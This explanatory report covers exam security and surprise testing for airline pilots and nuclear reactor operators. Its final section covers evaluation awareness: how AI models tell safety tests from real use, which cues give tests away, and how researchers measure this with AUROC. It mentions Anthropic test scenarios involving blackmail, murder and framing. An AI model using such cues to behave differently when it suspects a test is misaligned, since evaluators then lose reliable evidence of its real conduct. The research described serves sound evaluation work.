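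An airline could also measure difficulty directly, with a method that examination boards use for written tests. It would give every crew the same two event sets and vary the other three. If crews with one version did as well as everyone else on the common events but worse on the rest, that version was probably too hard, and the airline could adjust the standard or replace an event. AQP airlines already keep the grades they would need. Crews would soon find out what the common event sets were, so the airline would have to change those regularly too.

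## Limits on reused and leaked scenarios in nuclear operator examinations

The FAA only advises airlines to update their scenarios every year, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its inspectors numerical limits on how much of one test for reactor operators may repeat another. The NRC can also cite a plant for a leaked test even if nobody meant to cheat.

### The yearly and two-yearly tests

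Reactor operators in requalification take an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), the procedure for its plant inspectors, counts the operating test as annual if the plant gives one in every calendar year, so tests can be well over 12 months apart. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025), a collection of answers to industry questions, accepts a schedule with tests in December 2023 and June 2025, though the agency encourages plants to test about every 12 months.

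In one part of the operating test, each operator performs at least five short tasks, called job performance measures, while an evaluator watches. At least two of the five should require the operator to switch to an alternative method in the plant's procedures. In the other part, each operator takes part in at least two simulator scenarios, each normally lasting about an hour. A scenario should contain at least five malfunctions, one of them after the crew has started using the emergency procedures, and at least one major disturbance of the plant. The written examination should have at least 30 questions.

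### Why the tests leak

A running reactor needs operators at the controls day and night, so a plant tests one group or crew a week rather than everyone at once. With five crews, the last has four weeks to hear about the test from the first, much as airline crews have passed LOE scenarios on to one another. The NRC tells its inspectors that this is why plants need several versions of each examination.

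Plant staff also write the tests. From 1987 to 1993, the NRC conducted its own requalification examinations, but it concluded that it was largely duplicating the plants' work and changed the rule in 1994. Since then, the plants have tested their own operators and the NRC has inspected their programs. Plants have to try out a new scenario before using it, and the people best qualified to do so are often licensed operators, who have to take a test themselves.

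The NRC's *Summary Of Licensed Operator Requalification Inspection Program Findings* (1995) reports findings from more than 50 early inspections. Some plants did not sufficiently control how many items they reused from practice examinations or from tests given in earlier weeks or years. Others revised their simulator scenarios between crews but hardly changed the malfunctions, their order or the required actions. Some plants let trainers who knew the test keep teaching, and some did little to keep operators apart during it. The notice does not count the plants with each problem, so it is better evidence of how tests leaked than of how often they leaked.

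The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, usually known as NUREG-1021, warns that a simulator's saved files and display screens could also reveal a scenario while staff are still trying it out. Many simulators automatically save the state of the simulated plant, sometimes every minute, and some can show a scenario live on screens in other rooms.

### Rules for new and experienced operators

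Section 55.49 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations prohibits applicants, licensed operators and plants from doing anything that compromises any operator examination. An activity compromises an examination, regardless of intent, if it affected the examination's "equitable and consistent administration" or would have done so had nobody detected it.

The more detailed rules depend on whether the test is for a first license or for requalification. NUREG-1021 governs initial licensing and any requalification examinations that the NRC conducts itself. Plants must follow it in their own requalification tests only if they have made it part of their program. Inspectors judge those tests by the inspection procedure, which has its own security checklist.

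| | Initial licensing | Requalification |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats from one day or week to the next | No reuse of tasks or scenarios, even the next day | Less than half of the questions, tasks or scenario events, within one round of testing |
| Repeats from earlier years | No specific limit on questions from the past two examinations | The tests must differ, but there is no set number |
| Repeats from practice tests | No questions from the final practice examination, unless separate teams wrote the two | No set number |
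| People who know the content | Plant staff sign a security agreement and stop teaching the applicants | Operators may not face items they wrote, validated or gave to others |

When an operator fails a requalification test, the plant may not reuse any of its items unchanged in the retest. If the plant reuses a scenario, the NRC also expects it to change every event enough that the operator has to do something different. This standard would have ruled out the superficial revisions of the 1990s, but the checklist applies it only to retests.

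The limit of one half saves plants a lot of work. Suppose a plant tests five crews in five weeks and gives each crew five individual tasks. If it never repeated a task, it would need 25 tasks. Under the limit, two of the five tasks can be repeats in each week after the first, so it needs only 17.

But a leak can still change a result under this limit. On a 30-question written examination with a pass mark of 80 percent, up to 14 questions may be repeats. An operator who can answer 70 percent of unfamiliar questions would probably fail without a leak. If the operator has learned the answers to all 14 repeats from colleagues, the expected score is 14 + 0.7 × 16, or about 25 out of 30, which is 84 percent and a pass. A limit of 25 percent would allow only seven repeats, and the expected score would be 77 percent, below the pass mark.

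Someone in the industry suggested a limit of 20 to 25 percent, mainly because plants wanted a clear number. The NRC declined to set one limit for all plants, pointing out that repetition does less harm if, for example, a plant does not hand out its examinations until every crew has finished. The agency also said it could not enforce a numerical limit that was neither a regulation nor a commitment by the plant. An inspector who criticizes a plant for repeating items has to show that the repetition compromised the test or made it worse at telling strong operators from weak ones.

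Under a 2003 revision of the inspection procedure, inspectors were to look for leaks when more than half the items were repeats by checking whether crews' average scores rose from week to week or were unexpectedly high. With five equally good crews and no leak, the averages would rise every week only about once in 120 rounds of testing. A leak that helped only one or two crews would be much harder to detect, and later crews might also do better because they had more time to study. For operating tests, the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2005), a guide to rating inspection findings, states that an analysis of results is unlikely to reveal a leak.

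### Why a promise of confidentiality is not enough

In initial licensing, a plant could save work by giving a second group the same tasks and scenarios the next day. The NRC was asked why a plant could not do this if the first group signed a confidentiality agreement. The agency replied that banning reuse is the most effective way to minimize the risk of the exam being compromised.

The wording of section 55.49 suggests that a promise is not enough. An applicant might keep it and still reveal something, for example by asking an instructor about the procedure that had caused trouble that morning. Under the regulation, this would be a compromise if it affected the next group's test, even though nobody meant to leak anything. A broken promise would also be hard to detect, since both people involved would have reason to keep quiet.

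The NRC asks plant staff to sign an agreement before they see the details of a licensing examination, and it also requires them to stop teaching, coaching and grading the applicants, with a few exceptions. Plants have complained that this takes too many instructors out of the classroom. The agency was asked whether plants could instead rely on an instructor's integrity or the threat of legal penalties. It said it could be flexible in unusual cases but was unlikely to change the general policy.

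Another question, about requalification, concerned an instructor who happened to see a scenario, then trained the next crew and gave that crew the same scenario. The NRC said that this clearly raised doubts about the validity of the result and that the plant should probably give the crew an additional scenario.

Within a single week of requalification testing, plants may give several operators the same item if they keep those who have finished away from those who have not. This separation is easier to check than a promise of secrecy, because a plant can watch a group for a few hours but cannot watch operators who go home for a night or a week. Secrecy alone therefore does not easily explain why experienced operators may get up to half of the previous weeks' items while applicants may get none of the previous day's. The most likely reason is cost, since plants have to test every operator every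 year.

### The leak at Nine Mile Point

In 2005 and 2006, staff at Nine Mile Point Unit 1, a Constellation reactor in upstate New York, selected and validated simulator examination scenarios in a way that let licensed operators know a significant portion of the examination before they took it. On March 13, 2007, the NRC issued a notice of violation under section 55.49, without a fine. Its *OE Annual Report* for 2007 summarizes the case, EA-07-001.

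The summary does not give the percentage of overlap or describe how the plant corrected the problem. It attributes the problem to the plant's process and includes no allegation that any operator cheated, but a pass in those years was still weaker evidence of competence.

The NRC rated the finding White, the second lowest of four levels (Green, White, Yellow and Red). Under the NRC's 2005 guide, the rating for a leaked scenario depended on what the plant did when it discovered the leak, or should have discovered it. The finding was Green if the plant took compensatory measures immediately, but White if it did not and the operators returned to work, because the risk was then greater. The rating therefore suggests that Nine Mile Point did not act quickly enough.

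The guide also gave a White rating to a plant where between a third and a half of the crews failed the simulator test, provided that they retrained and passed before returning to work. So the NRC took a leak about as seriously as a high failure rate. This makes sense, because a plant knows to retrain the crews that fail, but a leak can let crews pass who need retraining. A plant that noticed an accidental leak in time could avoid a significant finding by rewriting the scenario or choosing another before the test.

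The NRC still rates requalification findings in this way, and it issued its *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* in July 2025. Every two years, inspectors ask the plant about security incidents since the last inspection. They also check that operators who helped write or validate a test were not tested on the same items, which addresses one way items can leak through validation. If a test has been compromised and the NRC has lost confidence in the plant, the agency can conduct the next examination itself.

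### What secrecy can achieve

Keeping a test secret prevents reactor operators and AI models from recalling that particular test, but they can prepare for a familiar type of test. An operator who has heard nothing from colleagues can still learn from the inspection procedure that about two of the five individual tasks will require an alternative method and that each scenario will probably get worse after the crew turns to the emergency procedures.

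The rules for initial licensing partly address this. Plant staff may not tell applicants anything that would help them predict the content, such as which of several question banks to study, though they may explain how the examination is put together. The NRC also warns against using the same starting point too often, because applicants would learn to expect it. For example, some tasks have to take place at low power or with the reactor shut down. A plant can meet this requirement by starting from a recent emergency shutdown, but the NRC wants plants to vary the conditions from one examination to the next.

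Keeping an examination secret also does not help if it is undemanding. In 1995, the NRC reported that examinations at some plants tested only memory and that some scenarios had critical tasks that were impossible to fail. Every crew would have passed those tasks whether or not the scenario had leaked.

The quality of these tests matters because the NRC uses them to infer how operators perform in the plant. Its *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2011) says inspectors can make this inference and compares it to the routine testing of equipment. The comparison is only partly right because operators, unlike equipment, can study for their tests. Some of what they learn will be useful in a real emergency. But to find out how they would handle an unfamiliar emergency, a plant has to change what they must recognize and do, as the rule on retests requires,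 and even then operators, like pilots, would enter the simulator expecting trouble.

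## Startle and surprise scenarios

Some instructors try to catch pilots off guard even though pilots expect trouble in a simulator. Regulators have encouraged this in training since the early 2010s, mainly because of accidents in which crews lost control of the airplane. According to a guide by an international federation of pilots' associations, quoted in AINonline (2012), startle helps explain why a pilot can fly a maneuver well in simulator training and get it wrong later. US regulators recommend surprise scenarios only for training, not for proficiency checks.

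### Two different reactions

Startle is an involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a loud bang. The muscles tense, and heart rate and blood pressure rise. The reflex starts within a fraction of a second and usually ends in about a second, though the stress that follows can last longer. Surprise is the reaction to finding that events do not match what the pilot expected. The pilot must then look for a new explanation, which may take seconds or minutes.

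Startle and surprise can occur separately. A bang may startle a pilot who knew it was coming, while a slowly failing airspeed indicator can surprise a pilot without startling them. In one simulator experiment, pilots took about two minutes on average to identify such a fault, partly because the reading drifted by only one knot per second.

Many serious failures cause both startle and surprise, and startle can then make surprise harder to resolve. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) explain that stress takes up working memory and weakens deliberate control of attention. A startled pilot therefore has less capacity to work out what has happened.

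### What the rules require

Congress ordered the main US change in 2010, after the Colgan accident. The resulting FAA rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), gave airlines until March 2019 to start training pilots to recover from full stalls and other upsets. An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees. Pilots repeat this training every 24 months. The rule also covers airlines in the AQP.

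The FAA had proposed in 2011 that airlines also grade these recoveries. The cargo airline Atlas Air objected that grading upset recovery would not improve pilots' responses and would probably do more harm than good. The FAA agreed that success is hard to measure because so many variables affect a recovery, and it dropped the idea. It also decided against grading full stalls, because a pilot can reach one only by flying past warnings that should prompt an immediate recovery. Checks still include recovery at the first sign of a stall.

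The FAA addresses surprise mainly in non-binding guidance. Its *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) recommends surprise in training as a potentially powerful lesson but adds that "Surprise should not be used during checking." Its *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) advises airlines not to evaluate upset training in a proficiency check, an LOE or any other session that puts a pilot's qualification at risk.

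| | Training | Graded checks | Use of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signs of a stall | Required | Required | Recommended in training, advised against in checks |
| Full stall | Required, with an instructor guiding the pilot | Not graded | Not required |
| Other upsets | Required | Not graded | Recommended in training |

In the United States, then, surprise is recommended in training but not required in training or checks. Pilots can still meet unexpected events in a traditional check or an LOE, but the session counts even if nothing surprises them.

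After the Colgan accident, the National Transportation Safety Board asked for training in stalls that were both fully developed and unexpected. The FAA lists this among the recommendations its rule addresses, but a pilot can complete the training without ever meeting a full stall unexpectedly. Pilots normally experience the full stall as a guided exercise, with the instructor explaining the warnings as they appear, and the unexpected scenarios in the FAA's guidance stop at the first signs of a stall.

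The FAA developed its approach to upsets with EASA and ICAO, which hosted a series of meetings on loss of control in 2012 and published a manual on upset training in 2014. EASA proposed its own rules on loss-of-control training in 2015. Landman and colleagues count these among the measures that require or recommend training pilots to manage startle and surprise. These measures concern training, and none of the seven items in the European-style proficiency check calls for a surprise. The graded evaluation phase of EBT may well surprise crews, but the surprise results from the format and is not a separate test item.

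### How instructors create surprise

According to the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook*, in traditional practice at recovering from unusual positions, the instructor often tells the pilot to close their eyes first. This removes any element of surprise because the pilot knows they will have to recover the airplane when they open their eyes.

An instructor can surprise a pilot by creating a false expectation. In the Dutch stall experiment, the researchers told pilots that the stall exercises were over. Airlines can take a milder approach by presenting the session as an ordinary flight and not briefing the crew on the upset. The FAA says instructors will have to be inventive and use "various ploys", and it wants them to learn how distractions work. A radio call, a search for other traffic or a task that keeps the pilot looking down can hide the start of a problem.

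Unusual timing also helps. Every pilot expects an engine failure just after V1, but the same failure may be less familiar while the landing gear is retracting or halfway through a turn. In one of the FAA's sample scenarios, the instructor reduces thrust at 1,000 feet above the ground on approach, so the airplane slows toward a stall as the crew prepares to land. In another, a controller tells the crew to climb to an altitude the airplane cannot maintain at its weight and that day's temperature. The instruction sounds routine, so the crew has little reason to suspect it.

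Some scenarios use misleading cues so that the crew's first explanation is wrong. For example, a simulated bird strike can damage the sensor that measures the angle of the airflow and set off a false stall warning. The crew should respond as if the stall were real and then work out that it isn't. Such a scenario tests recognition better than a standard maneuver does, because in a standard maneuver the first explanation is almost always correct.

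A crew that notices the problem early may never reach the planned surprise. The FAA treats this as the desired result, though the instructor may repeat the scenario to show how the warnings would have developed. Missing the surprise does little harm in training, but in a graded check the examiner would have evidence that the crew monitors the airplane well and no evidence of how it recovers from a stall.

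### Practice with and without predictability

In 2018, Dutch researchers tested whether unpredictable practice better prepares pilots for a surprise. They split 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random but with some changes to balance experience between the groups. The simulator behaved like a light twin-propeller airplane largely unfamiliar to the pilots.

Both groups flew 14 practice runs in about 30 minutes of flying: six takeoffs with an engine failure, four low passes over a runway with a rudder failure and four low passes with an engine failure. The researchers told the predictable group what would fail and how to respond. Before the takeoffs, they also told this group when the engine would fail and whether to stop or continue. The predictable group finished all the runs of one type before starting the next and mostly repeated identical versions.

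The unpredictable group flew the runs in pairs and switched between types. Before the first run of each pair, the pilots knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers explained the problem before the second run but changed details such as when the failure occurred or which engine failed. They also added turbulence and reduced visibility to some low passes.

The main test took place at a different airport, with a short runway. During takeoff, the right engine slowly lost power until it produced 40 percent of its thrust. Later, the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practiced managing uneven thrust but not landing with it. Below about 80 knots, the controls could no longer counter the pull of one engine at high power, so adding power at low speed made the airplane harder to control. A pilot could land by keeping the speed up or by using little power and descending more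 steeply.

| | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight with helpful uneven throttle | 46% | 18% |

If the type of practice had made no difference, a split of the 11 successful landings at least this uneven would occur by chance in about 1 in 180 experiments. The pilots' use of the throttles may explain the difference. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse. Two others used uneven throttle settings, but only in the wrong direction.

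The unpredictable group did not name either failure significantly faster in this test, but some pilots never named them, so there were few times to compare. The group's better landings therefore probably came from understanding how power and speed affected control rather than from spotting the failures sooner. Its pilots also rated the events as easier to understand and less surprising, which fits this explanation. During practice, they had taken longer to identify several of the failures, much like the learners who did worse in mixed practice but better afterward.

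Before the main test, the pilots faced another surprise, unrelated to uneven thrust, in which the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low. The unpredictable group identified the fault after 118 seconds on average and the predictable group after 136, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups also reported similar levels of surprise and startle. With so few pilots, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Unpredictable practice helped where pilots could apply what they had practiced, but this test gives no good evidence that it makes them better at handling surprises in general.

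The pilots practiced only briefly, were not trained to proficiency and took the test soon afterward, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last until the next proficiency check. Three pilots in the unpredictable group had lost roll control during practice and may have learned from it, although the difference in landings remained significant without them. The experiment changed the warnings, the variety and the order of the runs at once, so it cannot show which changes helped. The results support making airline practice less predictable, but they do not show that checks should include surprise.

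### A procedure for calming down

Airlines can also teach pilots how to respond to surprise itself. Landman and colleagues tested a four-step procedure called COOL in 2020:

1. Calm down: take a deep breath, sit up straight, and relax the shoulders and hands.
2. Observe: read out the basic instruments without trying to explain the problem yet.
3. Outline: decide what the problem probably is.
4. Lead: make a plan and carry it out.

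Twelve airline pilots learned the procedure and practiced it in the simulator. Another 12 heard the same general briefing on startle and surprise and flew the same practice scenarios, but did not learn the procedure. Each pilot then flew four test flights alone. On these flights, a flap failed on one side, cargo slid toward the tail during takeoff, a bird strike set off a false stall warning, or the airspeed indicator became unreliable.

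Pilots who had learned COOL met an average of 60 percent of the criteria for good decisions, such as flying higher to leave more room for error, while the control group met 34 percent. Both groups met half of the criteria for diagnosing the problem, so the procedure did not seem to help pilots find the cause. It may, however, have encouraged them to allow a larger safety margin.

Pilots who knew the COOL procedure met 55 percent of the criteria for immediate control of the airplane, compared with 78 percent in the control group. When the flap failed, all 12 pilots in the control group kept the bank within 40 degrees, but only eight of the 12 COOL pilots did. After the cargo moved, COOL pilots let the nose rise too far in eight recorded cases. In five of these, the pilot began reading out the instruments before recovering. One pilot took a deep breath and started the procedure while the airplane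 was still stalling.

The researchers had told the pilots to control the airplane first. They suggest that some pilots concentrated too much on trying out the procedure because they knew the experiment was about it. Testing the pilots immediately after training may have exaggerated both the benefit and the harm. The researchers recommend simplifying the procedure, practicing when to use it and perhaps adding a first step such as "Fly". In an airline cockpit, one pilot could fly while the other read out the instruments.

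The pilots rated the procedure as useful, but they did not report less anxiety than the control group. An examiner would also have to be careful about giving credit for it, because a pilot who recites all four steps is easy to grade but may be reciting them when the airplane needs attention.

### Urgent and less urgent surprises

In the 2025 experiments with trainee pilots, the engine failure in the twin-engine simulator badly affected their flying, but their average error with the minor instrument fault was the same as on a flight with no failure. An unexpected event evidently does not have to make someone fly worse if it leaves enough time to think.

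Peng and colleagues also measured stress. The trainees' heart rates averaged 91 beats a minute with the engine failure and 85 with the instrument fault, and their anxiety scores averaged 41.0 and 33.9, respectively. In the single-engine experiment, however, neither measure differed significantly between the urgent stall and the less urgent instrument fault. Anxiety scores there averaged 33.4 and 33.5, both higher than before the flights.

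Peng and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the single-engine airplane protected the trainees. That may be true, but the urgent event also changed from a stall, which trainees regularly practice, to an engine failure in a more complex airplane. The experiments cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of the event. The trainees also averaged only about 240 flight hours, so the results may not apply to airline crews.

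It is also unclear how surprised the trainees were. Each flew the tasks one after another, so anyone who had met one failure had reason to expect another. The researchers measured heart rate and anxiety but did not ask the trainees to rate their surprise. Their results are better evidence about urgent events than about unexpected ones.

### When surprises become familiar

When airlines repeat a surprise, pilots can get used to the type of event, to being surprised in general, or to an instructor's favorite trick. This may be partly desirable in training. For example, some airplanes have a stick pusher, a device that pushes the control column forward to prevent or end a stall, and a pilot who has felt it before may be less likely to fight it. The FAA reports that most instructors see pilots pull back against the pusher on their first encounter, whatever they learned in the classroom, so it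 recommends repeating the exercise until pilots let the device work. But a test loses much of its value as a surprise once pilots are used to it.

Pilots in the Dutch stall experiment rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.2 and 5.8 for the two groups in the COOL experiment. The comparison is rough because the events differed, but the COOL pilots knew that startling and surprising events were coming. Making pilots doubt whether anything will happen may therefore surprise them more than hiding only what will happen. An airline cannot do this often, because a pilot who was told the exercises were over and then faced a stall is unlikely to believe it the next time.

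An airline could include some simulator flights in which nothing goes wrong, so that pilots do not take a quiet flight as a sign that a failure is coming. This would take up simulator time but would make the training more like ordinary flying, where pilots go for years without a serious failure.

The FAA proposes three other measures. Airlines should have many possible events available, since pilots will otherwise anticipate them. They should use the events only where nobody can fail, because grading would give pilots a reason to tell colleagues what to expect. This rules out using the events in a check. Airlines should also explain to pilots that revealing a surprise deprives a colleague of the chance to examine their own reactions.

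### Unrealistic events and wrong responses

An instructor who tries too hard to surprise pilots can teach them dangerous reactions. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed shortly after takeoff from New York, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The first officer had reacted to another airplane's turbulent wake with unnecessary and excessive use of the rudder pedals, and the resulting forces tore off the vertical stabilizer, the upright part of the tail.

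The FAA's 2013 rule recounts that investigators found the design of the rudder system and parts of the airline's training program had contributed to the accident. In one simulator exercise, pilots had to recover from an extreme bank. The investigators concluded that this exercise could have led the first officer to overestimate the effects of wake turbulence and to associate it with aggressive recoveries. They could not establish exactly what he had learned from it, but the case shows why a startling event in training also has to be realistic.

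A simulator may respond differently from the airplane outside the conditions for which it has reliable data. It also cannot reproduce strong, sustained forces, so a pilot may learn control movements that would feel and work differently in flight. The FAA therefore requires instructors to learn the limits of each simulator they use. It also warns them against trying to trap pilots or destroy their confidence.

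### What a graded surprise would measure

If an airline ignored the FAA's advice and graded pilots on an unannounced stall, a pilot who did badly might not know the recovery, might not have recognized the stall, or might have been too startled to do what they knew. These problems need different training. An ordinary maneuver check can largely rule out not knowing the recovery, but one surprise test is not enough to reliably tell a failure to recognize the stall from startle.

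Pilots may also differ in how strongly they startle. The researchers in the 2018 experiment suggested this as one explanation for the variation in startle ratings, though the pilots may have understood the scale differently. If the differences are real, two pilots with equal knowledge and flying skill could receive different grades because one reacts more strongly to a bang.

One reasonable argument for grading them differently anyway is that passengers need a pilot who can act under stress, and an airline might want to know which of its pilots cannot. But the simulator does not create the fear of a real emergency, so a pilot who stays calm there may not stay calm in flight. The airline would also need a way to help pilots who failed. The COOL experiment suggests that teaching them a calming procedure could improve their decisions but make their immediate flying worse.

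A surprise is also hard to retest. An examiner can ask a pilot to repeat an ordinary maneuver, but a second unannounced stall would be much less surprising. The examiner would have to either rely on a single attempt or use a different event, which might be easier or harder. Both are weak grounds for a grade when the pilot's job is at stake.

An airline could instead record pilots' first responses to an unannounced event without penalty and combine the results across the fleet, as it does with first-look maneuvers. If many pilots pulled back on the controls during a surprise stall, the airline would know to change its training, even if it could not predict which pilots would do the same in a real stall.

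## How AI models recognize that they are being tested

A pilot in a simulator knows it is a simulator, but an AI model can't be certain whether it is being tested. Tests and real requests both reach it as text, and it can tell them apart only by what the text contains.

These models are large language models, which learn to predict what comes next from vast amounts of text and are then trained further to follow instructions. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Many also work as agents, using software tools to edit files, run commands or search the web, and reading the result before taking the next step.

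Before releasing a model, the developer runs evaluations. Some measure what the model can do, such as fixing software bugs, and others look for what it tends to do, such as deceiving a user when a lie would help it finish a task. The developer publishes the main results in a system card, a report that accompanies the release. These results are useful only if they predict how the model will behave in deployment, when real users give it tasks.

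Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that training that rewards good results teaches the company's models to use this "chain of thought" to try different strategies and catch their mistakes. Researchers can read the reasoning, which sometimes mentions a test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested rather than deployed. The term refers to distinguishing test text from deployment text and does not imply consciousness. A much-quoted example appears in *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025), a news report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. During safety tests, the model's replies to researchers included, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

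### What gives a test away

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between cues that a model is being tested that come from the task and those that come from the environment around it, such as the user's messages and the output of software tools. The study is from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its tests use Petri, a program in which a second AI model plays the user and invents the tools' replies. Without detailed guidance, the second model may supply suspiciously convenient tools, write obviously fake tool output or behave unlike a real user.

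To separate the two kinds of cue, Souly and colleagues collected records of their own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They then simulated the same jobs in a more carefully built environment and asked several Claude models to identify the test in pairs of real and simulated transcripts. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But when the simulated job was AI safety research that the model could sabotage, every model tended to rate it as more test-like than the real records, so the convincing environment did not hide the unusual task. The comparison is imperfect because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real transcripts, while each judging model produced its own simulated ones.

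Cues from the task may be impossible to remove. Evaluators want to know what a model would do in high-stakes situations, but developers rarely deploy models in them, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion would do little harm if the same tasks also occurred in deployment, because the model would suspect a test there too.

A familiar format is another cue. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring, and many look like school exams. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, counted how often Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download, mentioned a test in its reasoning. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, the model identified a test question in 34.5 percent of answers but never mentioned an intention to evaluate it. On HarmBench, a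 set of harmful requests, it mentioned a test question in only 0.5 percent of answers and an intention to evaluate it in 14 percent. A model can evidently recognize an exam question without treating the exchange as a check on its conduct, so a single figure for "awareness" may combine two kinds of recognition.

The same model also raised false alarms. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its reasoning mentioned an intention to evaluate in 9.5 percent of cases. Some of these may not have been mistakes, because many WildChat users were trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards and so were, in a sense, testing it.

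A request may also look like a test because it lacks a real user's purpose. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ask models whether a slightly wrong answer would hurt anyone, whether the user already seems to know what a good answer looks like, and whether the conversation has the informal wording and follow-up questions of ordinary use. A neat, self-contained problem with one correct answer and no consequences looks like a test on all three counts.

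Models can interpret the same cue differently. One EvalDetectBench transcript contains a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and a note that somebody will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classified the request as practical work, reasoning that real jobs also involve reviews.

Extreme scenarios are especially easy to recognize. One set of Anthropic's tests gave models a chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. According to a passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic did not publish the full results because the model had often stated in all three scenarios that it was being tested. The other tests in the set were close variants, so Anthropic expected that the model had recognized those too, even where it did not say so.

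### Asking the model

The most direct way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), reported the first systematic measurement of this kind, using nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

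AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model gives two test transcripts scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and two deployment transcripts scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four pairs to compare:

| Test transcript | Deployment transcript | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
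| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

The total is 3.5 points out of 4, so the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5. A model that called everything a test would correctly identify every test but still get 0.5, because every pair would be a tie.

EvalDetectBench updates this method for newer models. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. The deployment transcripts came mainly from public chat collections and voluntarily shared coding sessions. Twelve models acted as judges. For each transcript it read, a judge answered up to five questions with either "evaluation" or "deployment". The judge's score for the transcript is the share of "evaluation" answers, so four out of five gives 0.8.

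The AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three big families, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. The Claude comparison is weaker evidence of progress over time, because Haiku is a smaller type of model than Opus. Four models with downloadable weights scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

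These figures show that the judges can separate the two sets of transcripts, but part of the separation may come from how Li and colleagues assembled the sets. Ordinary chats make up 76 percent of the test transcripts but only 56 percent of the deployment transcripts, and the rest record agents' work. A judge that called every chat a test would get an AUROC of about 0.60 without recognizing anything. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore too low a baseline for this collection, although the judges did far better than 0.60.

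### Two corrections for bias

Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions can make a model look less aware than it is. Needham's team had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for all nine models. In EvalDetectBench, each judge gets its own set, chosen by testing all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions from a list of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts and keeping the one with the highest AUROC.

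With so many combinations and so few transcripts, the best-scoring combination could have won by luck. Li and colleagues therefore tested the selected questions on transcripts that had not been used to select them, using four of the models. For three of these models, the selected questions still matched or beat the fixed set once three or four questions were used, and for the fourth they did about as well. The change raised AUROC by up to 0.08 for three of six leading models, but did not raise it for the other three.

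Small differences in how a question is worded can greatly change how often a model appears to recognize a test. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether the motive behind certain benchmark tasks was to get practical work done or to measure performance, and it almost always chose practical work. When they asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from real use, it chose the benchmark about nine times in ten or more. The two answers are compatible, because a benchmark can consist of practical work. But a researcher who used only the first question would have concluded that GPT-5.4 hardly ever recognized these tests.

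The second bias comes from the deployment transcripts. People share sessions with many different assistants, and the assistant's style affects how real a conversation looks. Li and colleagues had six models judge transcripts from one another, about 50 for each pairing. All six judges rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model had written the transcript accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. The assistant's style mattered more than the users' requests. When each judge saw only a user's first message and its own reply, the requests made to Opus 4.5 looked the most test-like.

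To correct for this, Li and colleagues compare each deployment transcript with others from the same model family and of the same type, chat or agent. Suppose a transcript scores 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. It lies half a standard deviation above average. If transcripts from the judge's own family average 0.5, with the same spread, the equivalent score is 0.6. The corrected score gives this a weight of 10 percent and the original a weight of 90 percent:

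0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78

The adjustment is tiny, yet it raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, perhaps partly just by breaking ties. Five questions allow only six possible scores, so many transcripts have the same score, and the correction changes only the deployment transcripts' scores. In the four-transcript example above, lowering the tied deployment score from 0.6 to 0.59 would raise the AUROC from 0.875 to 1. The correction does bring the results closer to those obtained with transcripts from the judge's own family alone, as intended. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 does not include the correction.

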